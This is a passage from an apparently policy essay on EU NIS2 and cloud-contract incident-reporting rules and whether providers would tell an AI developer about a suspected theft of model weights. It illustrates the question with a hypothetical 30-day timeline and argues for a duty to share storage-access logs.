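Under the directive, a significant incident includes anything "capable of" causing considerable damage to others, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The theft of a frontier model would surely qualify. The Commission has added more specific tests for cloud companies. One is whether a "suspectedly malicious action" has compromised the confidentiality of data related to the service (Mayer Brown, 2024). The provider therefore doesn't need proof of malice, but it does have to conclude that somebody compromised the data.

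These reports go to the government. Under the European Union's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022), providers must tell customers only "where appropriate", and only about significant incidents likely to harm the service. Copying a model doesn't slow the service down, so a provider could report a theft to the authorities and argue that it had no duty under NIS2 to tell the developer. According to Irish government guidance, NCSC's *NIS 2 Incident Notification*, the authorities can inform the public, or make the provider do so, if this is in the public interest. The developer might then learn of the theft at the same time as the public.

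NIS2's rule on significant cyber threats comes closest to requiring a warning about a mere suspicion. Providers must tell customers who might be affected by such a threat what they can do about it and, where appropriate, what the threat is. But the provider judges whether one stray read is a significant threat. If it decides the read was only a near miss, the European Union's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information* (2022) makes reporting voluntary.

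### One unexplained read, followed for 30 days

Suppose an engineer at a provider finds that an internal account read an entire storage volume the previous night, and no scheduled job explains it. The volume is in an ordinary EU cloud region. It holds a model and belongs to a developer that follows the Code, but the engineer knows neither fact.

Day 1 is the day of the engineer's discovery. The table shows what happens if the provider never finds the cause, and what happens if it establishes on day 1 that an intruder copied the volume. In both cases, the contract terms are like Microsoft's and each company takes all the time it is allowed.

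| | Who must know if the cause stays unknown | Who must know if the provider confirms an intruder on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Probably nobody outside the provider | Nobody yet; the early warning is due on day 2 |
| Day 5 | Probably nobody | The national authority or response team, since day 2, and the developer, since day 4 |
| Day 30 | Probably nobody | The AI Office too, since day 9 |

A cautious provider might still suspect malice and send an early warning under NIS2. If it confirms an intruder, its final report is due around day 34, and the developer's first update to the AI Office is due by day 37. The developer doesn't have to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, because nobody has been hurt.

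Under terms like those of AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the provider might not have to tell the developer even about a confirmed intruder. If the provider said nothing, the developer's five-day deadline for reporting to the AI Office would never start, so the AI Office would not hear from the developer.

Even if the provider doesn't learn the cause, the developer might have been able to explain the read on day 1, because it knows whether it launched a server that night. If it hadn't launched one, it would have good reason to suspect a theft and would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days. Under the rules, a developer is therefore expected to act on a suspicion, while the provider, which has the log, can usually wait until it has confirmed a breach.

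None of these deadlines limits how long the provider takes to notice the read. If the engineer had found it 60 days after it happened and immediately confirmed an intruder, the AI Office might not have heard until day 68, even if every company had reported on time.

### Should providers have to share their logs?

If providers had to share their logs, a developer could look for thefts itself instead of waiting for the provider to confirm one. Samwald and colleagues point out that evidence in a developer's own records is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of an incident. The same applies to evidence that a provider holds. A developer with its own copy of the provider's logs could keep them for years. A legal duty to share logs could also stop providers from reserving important ones for customers who pay extra, as Microsoft once did.

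The developer is also better placed to investigate. Suppose a provider has 1,000 unexplained reads a year across all its customers, including three reads of one developer's weights. The provider's staff may reasonably assume that nearly all 1,000 are faults, but the developer could check its three against its own records in an afternoon.

One objection is that a provider's internal logs can expose other tenants. At one AI cloud, a badly designed monitoring dashboard gave SemiAnalysis's testers access to every tenant's logs. Microsoft's terms already bar a customer's auditors from seeing other customers' data, and AWS limits its breach notices to what confidentiality allows.

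Sharing logs could also weaken the provider's defences by showing a thief which actions go unrecorded. The thief might work for the developer or steal the developer's copy of the logs.

Providers may also worry that an early warning would look like an admission of fault. This is a weaker objection, since Google and Microsoft both state in their terms that a notice is not an admission of fault.

These objections are strong against handing over raw logs from shared systems such as hypervisors and networks, but much weaker against a narrow duty to report reads of storage volumes that the developer has named in advance. Each entry could give the time, the identity that read the volume, the amount of data and the stated reason, without mentioning other tenants or describing the provider's alarms. The developer would have caught the unexplained read on day 1, though it would still learn little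 about copies made from a running machine's memory.

Without waiting for a law, a developer could negotiate a contract that names weights as protected data and requires the provider to report any unexplained access within 24 hours, even if the provider hasn't confirmed a breach. In a partner-operated region, the contract would have to bind the local operator too. If only 5 to 15 companies develop models of this kind, providers could reasonably treat them as special cases.
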